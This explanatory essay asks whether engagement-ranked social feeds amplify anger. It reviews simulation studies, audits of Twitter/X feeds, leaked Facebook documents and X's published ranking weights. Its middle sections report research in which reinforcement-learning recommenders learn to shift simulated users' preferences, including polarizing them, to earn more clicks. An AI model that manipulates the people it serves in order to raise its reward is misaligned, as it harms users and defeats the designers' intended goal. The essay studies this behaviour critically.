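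Finally, a feed could give every user what they want on reflection and still harm the people those users enjoy mocking. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* argues that engagement signals and surveys both reflect individual values, so a feed meant to serve other values needs to model those values directly.

### Would a click-maximizer change its users?

All of this treats users' tastes as fixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*). He argues that the way to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views are more predictable. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in his BBC Reith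 Lectures that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximize its own reward.

Predictable users help a system maximize clicks only if it can use its predictions to get more clicks from them. A user who predictably never clicks doesn't help. Russell's claim also requires the system to give up some clicks now for more clicks later. Training a ranker only to predict the next click doesn't reward that trade, although the ranker may still change people by accident.

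Systems that do make such trades usually come from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) had such a program recommend 30 posts to each user, chosen from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and rewarded it for clicks. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The simulation assumed that whenever partisans saw a post from the other side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own.

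With left-wing users, the learner spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify them. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it didn't use the strategy on the centrist user because it had no way to change him. The strategy also worked on users who weren't included in training.

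The learner gained surprisingly little from polarizing users. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the learner nonetheless settled on polarizing users every time they retrained it. But the small gain also suggests that a company could give up this kind of manipulation with little loss of reward, at least in a world as simple as the one they modeled.

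*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a learner that plans ahead with a myopic one that maximizes only immediate engagement. The simulated users drift toward tastes that the feed will satisfy, and some tastes make users choose less randomly, which increases engagement. The paper scores the items users choose against three sets of tastes: those they have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

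| Ranker | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic ranker by pushing users' tastes toward one region, where they happily consumed content they would not have wanted before. The myopic ranker pushed tastes the same way, but less. Carroll and colleagues say that the penalty slightly reduces engagement, but this seems to understate the drop from 7.49 to 5.28, which is about 30 percent.

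Neither planner needed a hand-written description of how users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner picked this up by trial and error from a record of recent clicks. Carroll and colleagues also trained a planner entirely inside a model of users, which they had fitted to 7,500 logged sequences of ten choices each. When run on the simulated users themselves, it too moved them far from their starting tastes. Most large platforms presumably have far more data, though real people are far more complicated.

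A system might even exploit changes in users without planning at all. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic raised a reader's interest in it, and readers visited less if the top article bored them. The recommender was a small neural network that only predicted the next click. In some runs, they trained 20 such networks side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection made predictions more accurate and made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. It increased the shift only among networks with accuracy above 60 percent. Part of the gain came from losing readers who were hard to predict, rather than from changing readers' interests.

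Companies also keep the rankers that perform best in their experiments, and an experiment that follows the same users for months could favor a ranker that has made its users more profitable. This selection is much weaker than the simulation's, because a company compares a few candidates over months, while the simulation replaced networks every ten steps.

All three simulations assume that recommendations change people. Krueger and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which manipulation is advantageous. The simulations therefore show that if users change in exploitable ways, ordinary training methods can find and exploit those changes without anyone intending it.

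Deployed rankers only partly meet the conditions. The standard value function adds up predicted reactions to individual posts, so it doesn't plan. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described optimizing for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, but the two Facebook papers they cite concern a general-purpose software platform and a system for controlling how often Facebook delivers a product. Those papers are weak evidence about how Facebook's feed chooses posts. A ranker rewarded for a whole session might learn to exploit a user's mood, but it would probably need rewards that span months to gain from changing someone's politics. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice. Russell's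 claim is therefore a plausible prediction about systems that plan far ahead, not an established fact about feeds. The argument about attention biases doesn't depend on his claim, since a feed can exploit biases that people already have.

### Is anything misspecified?

An obvious objection to the alignment reading is that the company may be getting what it wants. If it wants advertising revenue and the feed produces it, the feed works as intended and the fault lies in the company's incentives. Calling this *misalignment* would then flatter the company, because the word suggests an engineering accident.

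This dispute is partly about whose goal counts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". If users are among the relevant humans, a feed can be misaligned even when it does exactly what its owner intended. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the person whose goals matter to be the user, the designer or the company. In their example, they assume that the designer cares about the community's well-being.

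The rest of the dispute is about facts. If a company given a free and accurate measure of user welfare would add it to its ranking, the fault was one of specification, but if the company would leave it out to protect revenue, the fault is one of incentives. When YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell in the short run, but YouTube reported a long-term rise in retention, so clicks had been a bad specification even by the company's own standards. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to quality signals, which probably reduces engagement in the short run, and that workshop participants generally believed many of these signals raise retention. Companies evidently correct a proxy when doing so is profitable, but this evidence doesn't show what they do when a correction loses them money.

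Both diagnoses can be right about the same feed. The gaps below the company's goal are mostly failures of specification, which better measurement could reduce without changing anyone's motives. The gaps above it come mostly from incentives, and revising the objective doesn't fix these because the person revising it has no reason to add what is missing. In an essay on aligning recommender systems, Vendrov and Nixon list both ways to learn from better human feedback and ways to change companies' incentives, such as media pressure and regulation.

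Critics measure engagement against what users say they want, which is also a proxy. People answer surveys carelessly or flatter themselves, and a feed can't ask about every post, so it has to predict the answers, which adds more error. Goodhart's law applies to those predictions too once a company trains on them. Still, not all proxies are equally bad. Clicks and survey answers probably fail in different ways, so using both can limit the damage from either. Carroll and colleagues add up their three scores for this reason and describe it as hedging their bets.

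The deepest objection is that "what users really want" may not be well defined. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the planning ranker served users better than any other ranker when judged by their final tastes, but much worse when judged by their initial tastes. Initial tastes aren't a definitive standard either, since people learn and outgrow old preferences. Random recommendations are a strange standard for natural development, because nobody's tastes develop that way. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measures are crude. They use them to flag changes that deserve a closer look and, in the planner with a penalty, to discourage such changes during training, even though some may be harmless.

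For changes in preferences, Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a standard that doesn't require deciding which preferences are real. In their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This leaves people free to change their minds because they read a good argument. But it doesn't cover a feed that shows alarming posts to someone who already can't resist them, since that person's preferences needn't change. If they click on every disaster story but sincerely say they would like fewer, there may be no fact about which they really want. If there isn't, the claim that the feed exploits them is neither true nor false, although we can still measure whether it amplifies disaster stories.

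## Audits that compare ranked feeds with unranked ones

Amplification is unusually easy to measure on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) because users can switch between a ranked feed, now called "For You", and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, now called "Following". An auditor can therefore collect both feeds without the company's help.

### How an audit works

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of the ranked feed while covering the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the chronological feed through Twitter's data interface. The participant then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about whether the author was angry, whether the tweet made the participant angry, whether it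 was political and, if so, hostile to the other side, and whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it.

On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, so the ranking replaced about three quarters of the tweets the person would otherwise have seen first.

The chronological feed serves as the baseline because it reflects the person's own choice of accounts. If 30 percent of someone's ranked posts are angry and only 20 percent of their chronological posts are, an auditor can report the gap as ten percentage points or as a ratio:

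amplification = (share in ranked feed / share in baseline feed − 1) × 100%

This gives 50 percent in the example. The two measures can give very different impressions. If abusive posts rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of a feed, amplification is 200 percent, but the user sees only one more abusive post per 500 posts.

### Twitter in February 2023

The table shows the main results from Milli and colleagues. The percentages for emotions count every answer above "not at all".

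| Share of tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author angry | 18% | 26% | +0.47 |
| Author anxious | 23% | 28% | +0.23 |
| Author sad | 17% | 21% | +0.22 |
| Author happy | 52% | 53% | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Expresses out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants more like it | 63% | 65% | +0.06 |
| Author angry, political tweets only | 52% | 62% | +0.75 |
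| Reader wants more like it, political tweets only | 60% | 56% | −0.18 |

The standard deviations in the last column measure how much users' chronological feeds differ from one another, not how much individual tweets differ. An effect of +0.47 therefore means that ranking increased the anger in the average feed by nearly half the typical difference between one user's chronological feed and the average.

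Milli and colleagues cite an estimate that people read about 30 tweets per session. At these rates, a session on the ranked feed would contain about two more angry tweets than one on the chronological feed, and about one more tweet expressing out-group animosity.

Ranking favored negative emotion specifically. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would favor all four emotions, but happy tweets were about equally common in both feeds. Anger rose about twice as much as anxiety, the closest thing to threat that they measured. The gap was wider among political tweets, at 0.75 for anger and 0.18 for anxiety. This is good evidence that ranking amplifies hostility and weaker evidence that it amplifies fear. The pattern differs from the one in the Upworthy headline tests, where angry words had no significant effect on clicks. Twitter's ranker predicted replies and retweets as well as quieter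 reactions, which may explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues also predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers for retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back. Readers did report slightly more happiness (+0.12), but also more anger (+0.27), anxiety (+0.12) and sadness (+0.09).

Ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about their political out-group (−0.17) and a little better about their own side (+0.08). Readers reported these feelings moments after reading individual tweets, and the feelings may fade. Field experiments by Guess and colleagues, which lasted up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on polarization.

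Readers' own hostility might have led them to see anger in opponents' tweets where none was intended. To check for this, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets. Its labels also showed more anger, partisanship and out-group animosity in the ranked feed. Among political tweets, the increase in anger was 1.47 standard deviations, about twice the increase in the readers' ratings. GPT-4's labels did not depend on the readers' hostility, but it could read only the text, so it missed images and linked pages.

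### What the chronological baseline hides

Chronological order is itself a ranking rule, and it favors accounts that post often. In the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones, and the New York Times appeared 529 and 135 times. Two accounts that post shopping deals were also among the five most common in the chronological feeds. News agency headlines and video game discounts rarely sound angry, so any rule that stopped prolific accounts from crowding out the rest would probably have made the feed sound angrier, even if it ignored engagement.

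It's unclear how much of the effect this explains. One way to find out would be to add a second baseline that shows one random recent post from each account the user follows. If that feed contained nearly as much anger as the ranked one, the engagement predictions would explain only a small part of the difference.

The ranked feed was also unusual at the time. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the ranked feeds, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. With 1,730 completed surveys and ten tweets per feed, he wrote roughly one ranked tweet in twelve. The news site Platformer had just alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. Outsiders can't tell from an audit which part of a value function moved a given tweet, and some of what the ranking did that month may have had little to do with predicted engagement.

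The sample was also unrepresentative. All 806 participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, used Chrome, and agreed to install software that read their feeds. They were more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large American election survey (56 percent compared with 43 percent) and more likely to be under 35 (53 percent compared with 33 percent). The high share of Democrats matters because ranking affected left-leaning and right-leaning users differently. It raised the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw from 8 to 16 percent, while left-leaning tweets made up 21 percent of the political tweets that right-leaning users saw in both feeds.

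The audit covers ten tweets per feed, and among those ten, the tweets nearer the top were no angrier than the ones below. This doesn't rule out that anger raises a tweet's score, because all ten come from the very top of a large pool of candidates, and their scores may differ too little for a pattern to appear.

Finally, each survey captured one moment, after ranking had already influenced whom these people followed and perhaps what those accounts posted. The chronological feed therefore contained some of ranking's earlier effects, so the comparison may understate the total effect of ranking by an unknown amount.

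Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), who also built the simulation of negativity bias on Twitter discussed earlier, audited the platform in the same period by comparing ranked and chronological feeds using data donated by volunteers. According to Milli and colleagues, this audit also found that the ranking selected more emotional content. Two separate teams are less likely to have been misled by the same quirk of recruitment, but a flaw in the chronological baseline would affect both audits.

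### Posts from followed accounts only

In the data from Milli and colleagues, 57 percent of ranked tweets were written by accounts the participants followed, compared with 69 percent of chronological tweets. The chronological figure is below 100 percent probably because followed accounts also retweet others. Switching feeds therefore changes both the order of posts and the pool they come from.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by looking only at posts from accounts the user follows. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected both feeds through a browser extension. They estimated which kinds of post from followed accounts were more likely to reach the For You feed.

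One audit classified posts by the values they express rather than by emotion. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and societal security and is divided into four clusters. A language model trained on human judgments scored each post for each value. The For You feed favored posts that express conservation, Schwartz's term for security, tradition and conformity to rules (coefficient 0.133), and to a lesser extent openness to change (0.034). It disfavored posts about achievement and power (−0.036) and posts about care for other people and nature (−0.054).

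Conservation in this sense differs from both conservative politics and threat. A post about societal security might warn of a crime wave or thank the fire brigade. Epstein and colleagues did not measure this difference, so their study provides little direct evidence about negativity bias. It is still relevant to the exploitation version of the claim, because participants also reported their own values.

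The study used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's order of the 19 values matches the other order exactly, −1 if it is the exact reverse, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The average correlation between people's values and those in the posts of accounts they follow was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation between people's values and the values that For You amplified was −0.15.

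| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by For You | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values amplified by For You, second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, because a person's ranking of the values accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how the feed ranks them. X's ranking was closer to being unrelated to its users' values than to being opposed to them. In the second study, which Epstein and colleagues preregistered as a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The difference between the parties is the more reliable finding because it appeared in both studies.

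### Replies, or the crowd?

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain why a feed that learns from people's behavior would amplify things they don't value. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to things they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement in the study, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, a 1 percent chance of a reply counts as much as a 27 percent chance of a like. If Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the feed could count those replies as interest and show them more such posts.

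The idea is plausible, and X's former head of product has since blamed the reply predictor for much of the feed's ragebait, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But the study's evidence for it is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people over 24 hours, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8 percent) were replies. From these, the researchers had to estimate how replying relates to 19 values, separately for two parties. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational and that he didn't want to speculate too much about why the parties differ.

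Some accounts of the study go beyond its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that disagreeable posts draw more engagement from users than agreeable ones. The correlations in the table suggest the reverse for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies. Only replies by Democrats went more to posts that conflicted with their values, and only slightly.

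There is another possible explanation for the same data. Epstein and colleagues also looked at the total likes, reposts and replies that each post had received from all X users. These totals fit Republicans' values better than Democrats', because posts expressing Republican values attracted most of the engagement. A feed that gives weight to general popularity would therefore serve Democrats worse even if they never replied to anyone, and it would do so by favoring what other users like rather than by exploiting a weakness of their own.

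If a user's own replies cause the misalignment, it should be worst for people who often argue and nearly absent for people who never do, whereas if popularity causes it, both groups should see about the same feed. This study had replies from too few people to test which explanation is right.

### Test accounts

Real users have years of history that an auditor can't see or control, so some auditors create their own accounts, often called sock puppets, and watch what the platform recommends to them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier examples. One team gave YouTube accounts politically slanted watch histories and tracked the recommendations that followed, while others ran accounts on TikTok and YouTube that followed scripted sequences of actions. Such accounts are cheap and easy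 to control, but scripted behavior, such as liking every third video, doesn't much resemble a person's.

Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model. They wrote 14 personas, combining demographic details from the US census with political types from a Pew survey, and created 1,120 accounts on X, 80 for each persona. The accounts ran from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. Each account had eight sessions a day, each lasting about ten minutes, half on For You and half on Following. The model read the text of each post and chose, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

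The For You feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than the Following feed did. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning content. Left- and right-leaning accounts both got more right-leaning posts, and right-leaning accounts got fewer left-leaning ones. A post counted as polarizing only if it set two groups against each other in moral terms, for instance by casting one as the victim of the other. Merely mentioning politics or religion wasn't enough.

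The agents could read replies but never wrote any, yet X showed them more toxic posts. A user's own angry replies therefore can't be the only cause. X may still have predicted that the agents would reply, based on the behavior of similar users.

The agents are less informative about attention biases. A person may slow down at an alarming post without wanting to. A language model reads every post in full before choosing an action, and its time on each post depends on how long the computation takes, so Morosini and colleagues don't treat dwell time as a measure of attention. The amplification in the agents' feeds must therefore have come from their deliberate choices, from what X had learned about other people, or from rules unrelated to engagement. Because the agents have no involuntary reactions, they can't be used to test the claim that a feed learns each user's involuntary reactions and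 caters to them.

As Morosini and colleagues acknowledge, For You draws on a wider pool of posts than the baseline, which is a common problem in these comparisons. X also helped shape the baseline, because the agents chose whom to follow from its page of suggested accounts. The data come from the weeks after a presidential election, an atypical period.

Within each persona, the researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer while keeping the model's instructions the same, which would be impossible with human volunteers. On average, these changes had almost no effect. For particular personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance. This suggests that X responds to such details in some cases, but that around half of the significant effects are due to chance.

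Sorting the accounts by ideology is more useful because each agent's politics were fixed before it saw any posts. Differences between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts therefore can't come from the feed changing the agents' politics. With real users, researchers often infer political leanings from behavior that the feed has already influenced.

All four audits studied Twitter or X, which limits how well their results generalize. The site has an unusual amount of politics, it has rewarded replies heavily, and its chronological feed is a natural baseline. A feed of short videos, mostly from accounts unfamiliar to the viewer, has no equally obvious baseline. An auditor would need to choose another, such as an account set to watch every video for the same length of time, and the result would depend on that choice.

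### Does ranking only serve what users like?

A defender of ranking can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that anyone is being exploited, because following an account is only a rough guide to what someone wants to read. Someone may follow a journalist for her furious threads about the government and have no interest in her lunch posts. A chronological feed shows both, while a ranked feed picks out the threads. The ranked feed would then contain more anger because it better matched what this reader wanted.

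Some of the evidence suggests that ranked feeds show people what they want to see. Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues rated ranked tweets slightly higher overall than unranked ones. About 30 percent of the feeds contained no political tweets, and those users may have had little to complain about. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, which means that much of what the feed learns from is a sign of approval.

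The defense that ranking selects what people want is weaker for political tweets. Users rated political tweets in the ranked feed lower than those in the chronological feed, though they should have rated them higher if the ranking were selecting the ones they wanted. The share of unwanted political tweets rose from 16 percent in the chronological feed to 22 percent in the ranked one. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The exploitation version of the claim predicts this combination of more use and lower ratings.

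The effect is modest, though. Even in the ranked feed, users wanted 56 percent of the political tweets they saw, and the ranking made things worse for them on about one political tweet in seventeen. It is also unclear what they disliked. Left-leaning users saw twice as many right-leaning tweets in the ranked feed, and they may have objected to the politics more than to the anger. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' ratings, the tweets that disappeared were mostly from the opposing political side. Someone who worries about echo chambers might even count the extra right-leaning tweets as an improvement.

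Strictly speaking, these ratings don't answer the objection at all, because it concerns the accounts people follow and 43 percent of the ranked tweets came from other accounts. Suppose that ranking had no effect on anger among followed accounts, so that 18 percent of their tweets were angry, as in the chronological feed. The ranked feed as a whole would still reach 26 percent if 36 percent of the tweets from strangers were angry:

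0.57 × 18% + 0.43 × 36% ≈ 26%

That figure is possible. Recommended strangers could account for all of the extra anger and some of the disappointment. If so, ranking within followed accounts was not the cause, though this wouldn't excuse the feed as a whole, since users didn't choose those strangers.

Epstein and colleagues restrict their analysis to followed accounts and find that, even there, ranking moves the feed away from users' stated values. But they measure what people value in life, which isn't the same as what they want to read. Someone who ranks caring first might want to see every report of cruelty to refugees, and someone who cares little for tradition might enjoy laughing at people who do. A feed can therefore conflict with a reader's stated values and still show them what they want to read.

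Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, came closer to asking users what they want from a feed. They let people set sliders for the values they wanted their feed to reflect, reordered posts accordingly, and compared the result with the order based on engagement. The two orders were almost unrelated, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They put the same post first in about 53 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Tau ranged from −0.57 to 0.67 across feeds, so some people's feeds matched their chosen values fairly well and others ran against them. Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Epstein and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation. The near-zero average also suggests that the engagement ranking is unrelated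 to people's chosen values rather than opposed to them, which is a milder fault.

The objection therefore fails as a general defense of Twitter's 2023 feed, at least for politics, but it could still be right about followed accounts. Settling that would require ratings of individual posts from followed accounts only, some selected by the ranking and some by recency. Milli and colleagues recorded whether each participant followed each tweet's author, and they have published their data, so this comparison may be possible without recruiting new participants.

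## Platform documents and published ranking code

Internal documents and published code sometimes contain the ranking weights that an audit can't reveal. They also give some idea of what a company knew when it chose those weights.

### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" by favoring posts that friends and relatives would talk about over articles and videos that people consume passively. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. To rank posts this way, Facebook assigned points to each type of interaction. The Wall Street Journal reported the values in 2021 from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial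 comment earned thirty.

The points reward effort, which is a fair sign of interest, but they don't distinguish a long message of condolence from a long insult.

According to the Washington Post's 2021 account of the leaked documents, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and fewer disturbing or violent posts, and were as active on Facebook as before.

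The result of setting the anger weight to zero is unusually direct evidence that one weight can add harmful material to a feed. If activity didn't fall, rewarding anger had gained Facebook little, and the fault lay more in how the ranking objective was specified than in Facebook's incentives. Facebook raised the weights on the love and sad reactions at the same time, however, so the result may not be due to that change alone. "As active as before" may also mean only that any change in activity was too small to detect.

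A post that angers people can still earn points for shares when the angry face has a weight of zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in 2021, in which an increase of two standard deviations in angry reactions was associated with 21 percent more reshares, the strongest association among the four reactions studied.

### What Facebook knew about engagement and quality

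In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to the line of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This is almost the exploitation version of the claim. But Facebook's rules cover nudity and much else besides hostility, so content close to the line isn't necessarily threatening. He also gave no figure for how much engagement rises.

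According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 also found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. Several participants in their workshop, drawn from Facebook and other platforms, had found that engagement and quality conflicted more for political and health content. Some also found the conflict especially strong for posts spread through long chains of reshares.

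In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise civic posts, its term for political ones, in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified ranking for civic and health content. Facebook's change is consistent with the model by Germano and colleagues, in which giving weight to shares polarizes a feed of political news. The change shows what Facebook had come to believe about comments and shares, but not whether political posts became less hostile afterwards.

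Findings of this kind can also mislead because feeds show only selected posts. If a feed shows only posts that score high on either engagement or quality, any dull post it shows must be high quality. Engagement and quality will then look opposed among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, but report that participants thought there was often enough other evidence to infer a real conflict.

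Leaked documents have limits that no statistical correction can fix. Haugen chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose which of those to publish. Alarming findings are also more likely to leak than dull ones, so counting the documents can't show how often ranking did harm. A memo may be a draft, or it may record one team's opinion or a test later found to be faulty, and many memos are undated. The people who set the ranking weights may never have seen a given memo.

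Lawsuits produce documents too, but lawyers select those to win a case. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing in which American school districts suing Meta, Facebook's owner, described an internal study called Project Mercury. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. Even if the plaintiffs describe it fairly, the study concerns leaving Facebook altogether, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else on the site.

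### Twitter's weights in 2023

Published code avoids some of these problems because the company releases it in bulk. In March 2023 Twitter published a large part of its recommendation system, though Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the release as heavily redacted. The main code lists the weights as adjustable settings with a default of zero, and according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the actual numbers come from a separate collection of code for training the models. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter had already updated the file containing the weights once since releasing it, so the published weights reflect only one point in time.

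Social Media Today lists the positive weights. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the tweet's author responds to has a weight of 75, and the chance that the user will stay in the conversation for at least two minutes has a weight of 10. Watching half of a video has a weight of only 0.005. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives negative reactions weights from −74 to −369.

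Here is how two posts might compare for one reader. The weights are Twitter's and the probabilities are invented.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Calm post: chance | Calm post: points | Angering post: chance | Angering post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.2% | −0.148 |
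| Total | | | 0.10 | | 0.29 |

The angering post scores almost three times as high as the calm one, even though the reader is three times as likely to like the calm post and four times as likely to dismiss the angering one. If authors respond to one reply in ten, the weight of 75 for author responses widens the gap by adding about 0.04 to the calm post's score and 0.23 to the angering post's.

The penalty for "not interested" is still a serious correction. In the table, the angering post would drop below the calm one if the chance of a dismissal rose from 0.2 to just over 0.45 percent, or about one reader in 220. But the penalty applies only when people use the button. Cunningham and colleagues found that controls of this kind often have low usage rates, and a reader who hates a post may well argue with its author instead.

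These weights multiply predictions about the person looking at the feed, so a reply from someone else can only change those predictions. It doesn't add 13.5 points to the post. Guides to gaining followers often misread the weights as a rule that one reply is worth 27 likes.

### What X published in 2026

X released new code in January 2026, and according to PPC Land, Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes a version published in May that relied mainly on one large neural network in place of the many hand-built components of 2023. X released the weights in August, and Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that this release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. X withheld the systems that use its AI model, Grok, to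 predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying spammers would exploit them. Outsiders can therefore examine how X rewards engagement, but not all of the systems meant to restrain it.

The new system still adds up weighted predictions. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), X cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. In the paper's collection of 40 million tweets about the 2024 election, the average tweet got about 39 likes, 8 retweets and 4 replies. With the 2023 weights, those would be worth roughly 20, 8 and 51 points, so replies would count for more than likes and retweets combined. With a reply weight of 5 and the others unchanged, replies would be worth 19 points, about the same as likes.

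In the example above, that single change reverses the order. The calm post falls to 0.06 and the angering post to 0.03. But the result is fragile, because X seems to have changed other weights as well. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" in August at −43.2. With these figures, the two posts come out practically level, at about 0.10 each. (Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so his figures need checking against the code.)

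Mick also describes rules in a later release that affect hostile posts. X labels some posts as pushing people to reply and, according to its notes, no longer counts predicted replies for them. He couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because one of the switches isn't in the public code. Posts that X labels as insulting people don't reach the For You feeds of non-followers.

Another rule, which X had built but not switched on, would cut the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 70 percent if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity", but the ratio is a crude indicator of it, since people also repost flood warnings and appeals for missing children. In Li and Gao's collection, the averages work out to 21 reposts per 100 likes, so the rule might penalize much political discussion regardless of tone.

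### Bier's claim

On August 18, 2026, after press coverage of the study by Epstein and colleagues, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post that 404 Media quotes. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He added that X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the month before, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

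The company's claim of a reduction is unverified, and Bier's post doesn't define ragebait or describe how X measured it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* notes that its writer's own feed suggested otherwise, but one person's feed is also weak evidence. The admission about the reply predictor is more credible than the claim of success, because it reflects badly on the company and Bier was in a position to know. It supports the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues suspected but had too few replies to test.

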